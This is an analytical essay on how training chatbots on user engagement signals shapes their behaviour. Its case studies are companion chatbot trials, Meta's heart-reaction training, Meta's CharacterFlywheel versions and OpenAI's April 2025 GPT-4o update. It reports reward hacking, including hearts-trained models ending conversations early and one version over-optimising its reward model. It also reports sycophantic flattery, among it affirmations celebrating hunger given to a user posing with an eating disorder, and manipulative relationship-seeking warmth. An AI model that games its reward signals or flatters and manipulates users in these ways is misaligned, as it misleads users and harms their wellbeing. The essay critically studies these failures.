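Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games. After three weeks, Replika had made no significant overall difference to users' social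 health or relationships, though a study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or personal use had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were very small, most of the original participants had dropped out, and people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the app. A randomized experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes it more plausible that chatbots displace time with people, though its participants were ChatGPT users who mostly used it for work. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person than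 those who gave them up for a day. A chatbot may therefore displace company even if it wasn't designed as a companion.

The most informative long trial for preference learning varied the chatbot's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's open models to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday.

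On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on the first day, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The warmer versions also left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, with no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. For every 23 people assigned to a warm version instead of a distant one, about one more person came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more. Moderately warm versions attracted people most, and the warmest put them off.

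Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. It isn't clear from that trend whether human-feedback training or deliberate design was responsible. But the trial suggests how ratings could contribute, because developers usually collect them after a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing. Collecting ratings a month later would reduce the warm versions' advantage without reversing it, and measuring whether people wanted more would favour those versions again.

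## Meta AI: training on users' heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and then tested them on live users. This training changed the chatbot itself, whereas Chai's reward models only chose among drafts.

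### Why Meta chose hearts

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Meta wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, the team compared each user's reactions on their first day with whether that user was active 8 to 14 days later. The regression controlled for other factors, including how many prompts the user sent that day. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of the user being active in that later period. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

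The relationship is weaker than it sounds. If 30% of users would otherwise have come back, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. If the heart ratio means hearts per message, ten points is the difference between a user who leaves no hearts and one who leaves a heart on every tenth message, which is a hundred times the average rate.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used signals such as the length and sentiment of users' next messages. Unlike those signals, a heart is deliberate feedback. But the absence of a heart is very little evidence that a reply was bad, because users leave nearly all replies without one, including good ones.

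### Predicting hearts

The team trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

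Han and colleagues then used the reward model to score how ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, answered the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests of those versions. The reward model is therefore a good predictor of how ordinary updates affect hearts, but it might not be for a chatbot trained to maximize its scores.

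### The live test

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. It then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts in each group.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
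| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some users send many prompts and some of those users leave many hearts. Chance could plausibly explain the moderate version's 9.7% gain, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 28%.

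The heart reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, close to the actual increases in hearts from users. The model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well at this level of optimization, and its mispredictions weren't the main cause of whatever went wrong.

Helpfulness scores, which come from a separate reward model trained on expert comparisons, fell by about 4% and 16%. The drops in points, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. They imply that the baseline's answer would be preferred about 52% and 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness are positively correlated in general, so the loss doesn't prove that the two conflict. They attribute it to a fixed optimization budget, in which helpfulness had 54% of the total weight in the aggressive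 version instead of 70%.

### A cheerful chatbot that says goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies didn't get longer. The team knew that models in training often earn higher scores by writing longer replies, and had made sure beforehand that the heart model didn't score long replies much higher.

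Cheerfulness may reduce accuracy, which the test didn't measure. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that five models adapted to sound warmer gave more wrong answers.

Nobody had added a safeguard against unnecessary goodbyes. Compared with the baseline, the aggressive version said "bye" about four times as often, and both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time.

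Han and colleagues trace this to users often leaving a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A user who gets useful advice, thanks the chatbot and receives a friendly goodbye might put the heart on the goodbye, even if they meant it for the advice. Nie and colleagues later found the same pattern in thumbs-up data from Meta's AI characters, and did not optimize directly for such signals.

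The team had worried about assigning credit when the examples come from separate conversations. It randomly discarded one answer from each pair in a public comparison dataset and found that a reward model trained on the remainder lost only about 3% in accuracy. This is reassuring about the missing pairs but doesn't address the goodbye problem, because the labels in that dataset still came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt. With hearts, the label also depends on the kind of conversation and whether the user was about to leave.

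The word "bye" can't account for much of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages containing it get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the tone and from other ways of ending a conversation. Goodbyes are useful mainly as an easily counted sign of what the heart model had learned.

The results are mixed for the specific forecast. Warmer language and larger gains in emotional conversations fit it, but ending conversations early doesn't if the expected trait is compulsive use. Meta's chatbot sometimes dismissed users who had just arrived, unlike the five companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues found using manipulative goodbyes to try to keep users from leaving.

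The general forecast does better. Chai got longer conversations by rewarding replies that kept users writing, whereas Meta rewarded a reaction that people give as they leave a conversation and got a chatbot that brought conversations to a close. The two companies' models and users also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal. Han and colleagues don't say that they predicted the goodbyes, although anyone who had read a sample of the hearted messages could have. A direct test would be to drop the hearts given at the end of a conversation, retrain, and see whether the goodbyes went away.

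### Why the link with retention need not survive

Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back, but training on hearts produced a chatbot that rushed users to end their conversations. These facts are compatible because the regression linking hearts to return visits compares different users, while training changes the responses that the same users see.

Imagine, with invented numbers, that half of all users are enthusiasts. They leave 180 hearts per 100,000 messages and 60% of them come back. The other half leave 20 hearts and 30% come back. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the average is 100 hearts and 45% retention. A more cheerful version now gets 28% more hearts out of everybody:

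| | Hearts before | Hearts after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 180 | 230 | 60% | 60% |
| Others | 20 | 26 | 30% | 30% |
| All users | 100 | 128 | 45% | 45% |

Hearts rise by 28% but retention doesn't change, because the new version didn't make anyone more enthusiastic. Repeating the regression afterwards would still show that people who give hearts come back more often, even if the early goodbyes had driven away a few people in each group. The regression therefore wouldn't reveal that loss.

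Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, classify failures like this as causal, meaning that acting on a metric can break its relationship with the goal. In their simplest case, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the metric without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example for reward models. Informative answers are both longer and better, so training on length makes answers longer without improving them.

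Controlling for first-day prompts removes some of the difference between enthusiasts and other users, but not the difference in how much they like talking to a chatbot. Conversation length may also partly explain the link between parting hearts and returning. More than half of the longest conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' data included a goodbye, so people who chat a lot have more chances to leave a parting heart and probably more reason to return.

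*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. They broadly expected this kind of bias whenever a company uses its logs to learn which short-term measures predict long-term ones. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where estimates from logs sometimes had the wrong sign despite extensive controls.

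Even if Meta's correlation were entirely causal, the aggressive version would have raised the odds of retention by only 0.02%. It raised the heart ratio by 0.028 percentage points, and each 10-point increase goes with 8% higher odds of retention, again taking the ratio as hearts per message. A small side effect of the early goodbyes could easily outweigh that gain.

A better check would be whether the versions that raised hearts in past experiments also raised retention. This check can mislead too. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, a 2024 paper on experiments at Netflix, points out that when two metrics are correlated across users, a group that happens to contain more keen users will score higher on both, which makes the experiment's effects on them look more closely related than they are. Past experiments also don't cover tricks that no one has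 tried yet. One specialist in Sigerson's group gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

The obvious alternative is to measure retention in the live test itself. The same specialists say that effects rarely change sign over time, and in 200 Netflix tests the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Han and colleagues report neither retention nor conversation length for their three versions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the goal under the original model's behaviour, and doing worse on the goal than that model did. If the goal is retention, the published figures are not enough to tell whether reward hacking occurred in Meta's chatbot.

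Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, did measure retention. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first compared reward schemes on simulated users. Weighting 17 signals by their measured association with returning raised predicted retention by 1.41 percentage points. Rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot raised it by 1.47 points, and using a mix of 26 signals with hand-chosen weights raised it by 1.54. The differences are too small to rank the schemes with much confidence, but weighting signals by their measured associations gave no visible advantage. The company then trained a chatbot on the 26-signal mix and tested it on about 6,700 real users per group. Seven-day retention rose by 2.6 points. Training on user signals can raise retention, at least for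 one product and a carefully screened mix.

### Refusals and remedies

People rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it should refuse. The heart model therefore gave some valid refusals low scores. Meta tried to filter out such examples with a small safety classifier, saw only a marginal improvement, and left them in, relying on the safety reward to compensate. The safety reward mostly did, though safety violations were more than a percentage point higher in both heart-trained versions. A later system, *WildReward* (2026), uses a language model to separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, so developers can discount users' annoyance at the first kind.

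To reduce the goodbyes, the team tried several weights and settled for a moderate one. The moderate version showed no repetitive goodbyes, but its "bye" rate still nearly tripled, and it asked as few follow-up questions as the aggressive one. The paper also suggests cleaner training data, stronger reward models and other signals, such as trust or retention, though it warns that retention is much harder to predict from a single reply. Adding more signals isn't a safeguard in itself. In an account of ChatGPT's training quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI describes "reward signals from a variety of sources", and the ones behind its April 2025 update included thumbs-up data.

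The most specific proposal is to reward hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. Meta gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so helpfulness apparently didn't directly affect which answer won on the prompts used for hearts. A pointless goodbye could win on those prompts as long as it stayed close enough to the original model's behaviour. Under the proposal, a goodbye in reply to a greeting should fail because it helps nobody. A cheerful sign-off in place of a useful question might still pass if the experts who trained the helpfulness model didn't mind it either.

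## Meta's AI characters: fifteen model versions tuned for engagement

Meta also offers AI characters, chatbots that play a persona on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its engineers spent about a year training the underlying model to be more engaging, in a programme called CharacterFlywheel that they described publicly in March 2026. They produced 15 versions of the model, seven before the product's public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The heart experiment was a single round of training at three strengths, so CharacterFlywheel is better evidence of where a chatbot ends up when a company keeps tuning it, as companies do with feeds.

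### One training cycle

Each cycle begins with recent conversations, at first from internal testers and later from the public too. Annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one. For part of the data, they chat with the characters and choose a reply at every turn. They also flag replies that break a character's instructions, and rewrite some of them.

Engineers train reward models on these choices and use those models to train the chatbot in two ways. The first is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it clears a threshold. Some examples come from 405-billion-parameter models, which Meta doesn't run for the public because smaller ones are more efficient. The 70-billion-parameter chatbot learns to imitate the examples. The second is reinforcement learning, which follows a short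 round of fixes for safety and style and makes the chatbot's own high-scoring replies more likely.

Before a release, the team runs standard benchmarks, has people compare the new version with the old one, and calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher. The team then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Once the new version is live, the team uses its conversations with users in the next cycle.

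Training on prompts from recent conversations makes a large difference to engagement. In one A/B test, the team trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Users who got the chatbot trained on the latest traffic engaged 10.6% more by Meta's measure of depth, which is defined below.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. On the next batch of comparisons from live chats with annotators, a reward model picked the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Once the team added that batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to between 63% and 67%. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what is engaging. When three annotators judged each pair, training improved accuracy from 67% to about 71% on the pairs where all three agreed, but by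 at most about a point on labels from one annotator picked at random. Still, disagreement alone doesn't explain why each new batch needed new training. The target seems to have moved as the conversations changed, so the 15 versions probably weren't converging on one fixed idea of an engaging reply.

The choice of training prompts can also skew a chatbot's behavior. To find hard prompts, the team chose those on which the scores of different replies varied most. It had considered taking the prompts with the lowest average reward, but long conversations score low whether or not they are difficult, and this method would have included four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

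### Breadth, depth and the results

Meta reports two measures of engagement for each test:

breadth = average over all users of (periods with any activity ÷ periods in the week)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

The periods are apparently days, and Meta gives total messages sent as its example of activity. If the average user chats on 2 days out of 7, an 8.8% gain in breadth raises that to 2.18 days.

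Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose 100 users each send 50 messages a week and another 100 each send 10, for a depth of 30. If half of the lighter users quit, depth rises by 22%, to 36.7, although total messages fall from 6,000 to 5,500. Breadth would fall in that case, so a rise in depth is more convincing when breadth hasn't dropped.

These are the results for the eight versions after launch, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns give win rates under two reward models, one built on user traffic and the other on internal traffic.

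| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user model | Win rate, internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
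| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. This is true for both breadth and depth, but the exception is version 8 for breadth and version 12 for depth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by more than chance could easily explain. The abstract gives the best depth gain as 19.4%, which the appendix lists for version 13, while the main text highlights 18.2%, which the appendix lists for version 11.

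Multiplied together, the eight results come to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth, if every gain lasted beyond its test week and added to the earlier ones. Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better replies. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which Meta credits with that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 let characters send pictures unprompted, which Meta describes as that version's main source of new engagement. The gains from version 11 on are therefore better evidence about training than the earlier ones.

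### Changes in style and skill

Over the 15 versions, the share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The appendix, whose figures differ slightly, shows positive sentiment rising from 47% to 56% by version 7, before the public launch. Much of the increase therefore came from annotators choosing engaging replies, rather than from selection based on the public's behaviour.

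This only partly fits the specific forecast. A less preachy character may have stopped lecturing people who didn't need it, or stopped objecting when it should have. The published measures of style don't include flattery or agreement with false beliefs, so they can't show which happened. Replies also got shorter, from an average of 52 tokens (words or parts of words) to 45. But the team monitored length, formatting and emoji throughout and intervened when they rose, so these figures don't show where training would have led without those interventions.

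Characters got much better at staying in role. In mildly adversarial chats, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts it fell less, from about 27% to 16% by version 15. Scores on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7, still below the 87.5% scored by Meta's unmodified Llama model. Annotators had flagged and corrected replies that broke instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that tuning for engagement alone makes models follow instructions better.

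The tuned models did worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model, and 66.6% on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, compared with 86.0%. By version 14 the MATH score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had dropped further to 55.8%. Training on any kind of social chat might have had this effect. But few people ask a fictional character to debug code, so engagement tests on this product would reveal little of such a loss.

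### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version under the reward model built on user traffic, at 70.7%. In the live test it had no measurable effect on breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model built on internal traffic rated it worse than the old version, scoring its reply higher on only 43.7% of prompts. Meta concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into replies that the user-traffic model couldn't score reliably.

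This is over-optimization in a live product, checked against users' behaviour rather than another reward model. The drop in depth barely exceeds its margin of error, but the lack of any gain is striking after such a high win rate.

The team responded by deciding that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a wide gap between the two reward models should count as a warning. Meta's results support watching the gap better than they support the cap. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% under the user-traffic model, yet they had the two largest gains in breadth. Meta describes version 14 as keeping to the new limits, but its win rate of 68.1% meets only a looser 70% limit that Meta mentions elsewhere in the same account. The gap between the two models was 27 points for version 12, the only clear failure, and no more than 11 for any other version. One failure is not enough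 to determine where a safe limit lies.

Capping the size of each step also doesn't limit how far the model moves in total. If eight versions in a row each beat their predecessor 60% of the time, and scores add up as in the Bradley–Terry model, the last would beat the starting model 96% of the time. Retraining the reward model in every cycle keeps it useful for models close to the current chatbot, which is a good reason to take small steps. But retraining can't correct a taste that annotators share in every cycle, such as a liking for cheerful replies.

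Another group at Meta found a clearer example of a score that works only when the versions being compared are similar in capability. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model on whether users of a different assistant came back within six hours, then used its scores to predict the results of seven-day A/B tests. In a batch of 113 comparisons, no confident prediction was wrong when both versions belonged to the same capability tier, but 31 of 32 were wrong when the tiers differed. The researchers fixed this by combining the score with other information, most importantly which version belonged to the higher tier.

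### Four biases in user signals

CharacterFlywheel's engineers also built models to predict whether a user would keep writing or press thumbs-up. In a small study, these models gave win rates similar to those of the reward model trained on annotators' choices. The team still did not use them directly in reinforcement learning, because it found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore scores a wordy answer above a question about what the user meant. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. Hearts followed a similar pattern, and training on them made Meta AI say "bye" too early.

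The other two biases come more from the conversation than from the reply. The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the signals well by recognising the use without assessing the reply's quality. It can also rely too much on the mood of earlier messages.

These biases should affect training differently. Reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt, so anything the prompt already determines raises or lowers all their scores together. A model that scores replies mostly by the topic or the earlier mood would therefore give weak guidance, but it wouldn't push the chatbot in any particular direction unless a reply changed the topic. For example, if romantic role-play attracts many positive signals, a chatbot could raise its score by turning an ordinary chat romantic. The tendencies to ignore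 clarifying questions and reward farewells are a more direct problem, because they favour one reply over another on the same prompt.

These findings support the general forecast, since each bias is a way to raise the signal without improving the reply, and the likely result depends on the signal. They also show that a company can predict some drift before training on a button by studying when people press it. The evidence is limited because the team found the biases in the signal models and didn't publish a live test of chatbots trained directly on those models.

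Meta still uses user signals as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies in rejection sampling. Like Chai's choice among drafts, this can only select replies that some model already produces. But Meta also trains its chatbot on the selected replies and starts the next cycle from the resulting model.

### Emoji without an emoji reward

Some of the drift may have had little to do with what annotators or users preferred. To test this, engineers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not directly affect the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

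Meta's explanation is that the chatbot copies the style of the conversation so far. The training prompts are real chats, and if earlier replies in a chat contain emoji, the next reply probably will too. A habit that appears in one version would then fill users' chats with that version and return in the prompts for the next. Relying on the most recent traffic, which helped engagement so much, would strengthen this loop.

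The emoji test doesn't prove this explanation. Removing the emoji leaves the excited wording around them, so the reward model could have favoured excited replies and raised emoji use indirectly. Another fix supports the explanation better. The characters overused phrases such as "OMG", which appeared in 4.1% of replies, and "mind blown", which appeared in 3.2%. After the team removed such phrases from its training examples and reinforcement learning prompts, the phrases became 60% less common in live traffic.

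A spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12 shows how hard it is to link a style to its effect on users. After version 12 did badly, the team took the spike as a sign of trouble and changed its data and its guidance to annotators. But version 11 had the same spike and one of the best results of the programme. There is also no spike in the appendix, where emoji use was measured on a different set of prompts.

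Engineers corrected these problems, although Meta describes the pattern of problems appearing and then fading as self-correcting. They could correct only what they had chosen to measure. Falling engagement also helped draw their attention to the emoji, a warning they would not have had about a habit that raised engagement while doing users some harm.

### What a one-week test misses

Across 286 comparisons, Li and colleagues found none with a clear effect at three days and a clear effect in the opposite direction at seven. This suggests that results tend to keep the same direction between the third and seventh days, but Facebook and YouTube saw results reverse only after weeks or months.

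The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives an idea of what a one-week test of this kind of product would miss, since it also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The relationship-seeking versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, which shrank by only about 0.36 points a session. Between 9 and 10 points would have been left after the first week's five sessions, so a seven-day test would have missed most of the decline. People assigned to discuss personal topics also relied on the chatbot more than those assigned to discuss politics, for example by wanting to talk problems over with it or acting on its advice. That gap grew, from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

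Some effects may take even longer to appear. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks did not differ from the control group in their sense of competence and autonomy at the end of that period, but theirs was higher two weeks later. The result may not apply to people who chat with characters.

None of Meta's published measures for the characters covers loneliness, attachment, time spent with other people or whether users were glad they had spent time chatting. Li and colleagues write of their own assistant that "Engagement is not user welfare". Meta's engagement figures are also averages, reported as percentage changes without the underlying levels, so a few heavy users could account for much of the 19% gain in depth.

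Longer tests would help, but each would still compare a new version only with the one in use at the time. If every version made people slightly more dependent, or slightly more tired of cheerful replies, most of the effect would appear in both groups of each test. To measure it, Meta would have needed a holdout, such as a random group of users kept on version 7 from the launch in July 2024 until the following spring.

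## ChatGPT in April 2025: the update that flattered its users

Version 12 of Meta's AI characters scored well with a reward model but did badly in a live test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in its live test too. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because users complained that it flattered them. It explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Journalists later reported a good deal that neither account mentions.

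### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

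By then users were competing to get ridiculous praise from ChatGPT. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished. In a more worrying test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

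People chose these examples because they were striking, and often wrote prompts designed to produce them. In its accounts of the update, OpenAI gives no figure for how often the new version flattered users compared with the old one.

### What OpenAI changed and what it suspected

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. Some concern whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and others whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the longer account, OpenAI was much surer about what it had changed than about which change had caused the flattery:

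| Claim | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | Stated as fact |
| No test required for launch tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift toward agreement | "Likely" |
| Each of the changes contributed | "May have" |
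| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The first account was blunter and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A *New York Times* investigation in November 2025 reached a similar conclusion. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could check this by retraining the same model without the new reward and seeing whether the flattery went away, but neither of its accounts reports such an experiment.

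The suspected mechanism is still plausible. Helpfulness fell in the same way when Meta gave hearts more weight. Changes that look harmless separately could also do damage together, because rewards add up while their effects on the odds multiply. As an invented example, suppose a model flatters people 1% of the time and three changes each raise the reward for a flattering answer by 0.1. With ideal training at β = 0.1, any one of the changes brings flattery to 2.7%, which a team might not notice, but all three bring it to 17%. A team that measured each change separately and added up the effects would have expected about 6%.

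### How the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI runs standard benchmarks, safety checks and a small A/B test, and has experienced staff try the model. The update's benchmark results generally looked good. The A/B test, which tracks thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, suggested that people liked the new version.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had just added to training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to praise, training on those ratings leads the model to praise them more, and the praise then raises the model's ratings in the test.

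Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The live test therefore helped OpenAI select HH, the flattering version it launched, although choosing among a handful of candidates is weak optimization compared with the training that produced them.

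This is some of the most direct evidence that a flattering chatbot can bring people back. But HH differed from the old version in memory, data and technical skill as well as in tone, and any of these could have raised the return rate. The size of the increase is not public.

OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specific objections from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The team's concerns may never have reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before launch,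 and the company had to choose between their judgment and the numbers.

OpenAI chose to rely on the A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

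HH's tendency to prolong conversations doesn't fit the general forecast well. Meta's engineers found that users of its AI characters often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so training on that button should favour farewells. OpenAI added a reward from the same kind of button, but HH tried to keep conversations going. OpenAI's users may press the button at other moments, or another part of the training may have produced the habit. Knowing that a company trains on thumbs-up data was not enough to predict how its chatbot would end conversations, though flattery was easier to predict.

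### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding.

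In March, before the April update known as HH, Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the secrets of the universe to them. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't explain those emails, because it was only introduced in April.

An older use of feedback might explain the flattery. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift toward user feedback in training had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily with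 it were not much better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. OpenAI kept using the method for later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump. This is one anonymous person's recollection of figures on an internal dashboard, and ChatGPT was growing for many reasons at the time. A published randomized comparison from OpenAI would have been stronger evidence. The general account is more credible, since OpenAI conceded in its post-mortem that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

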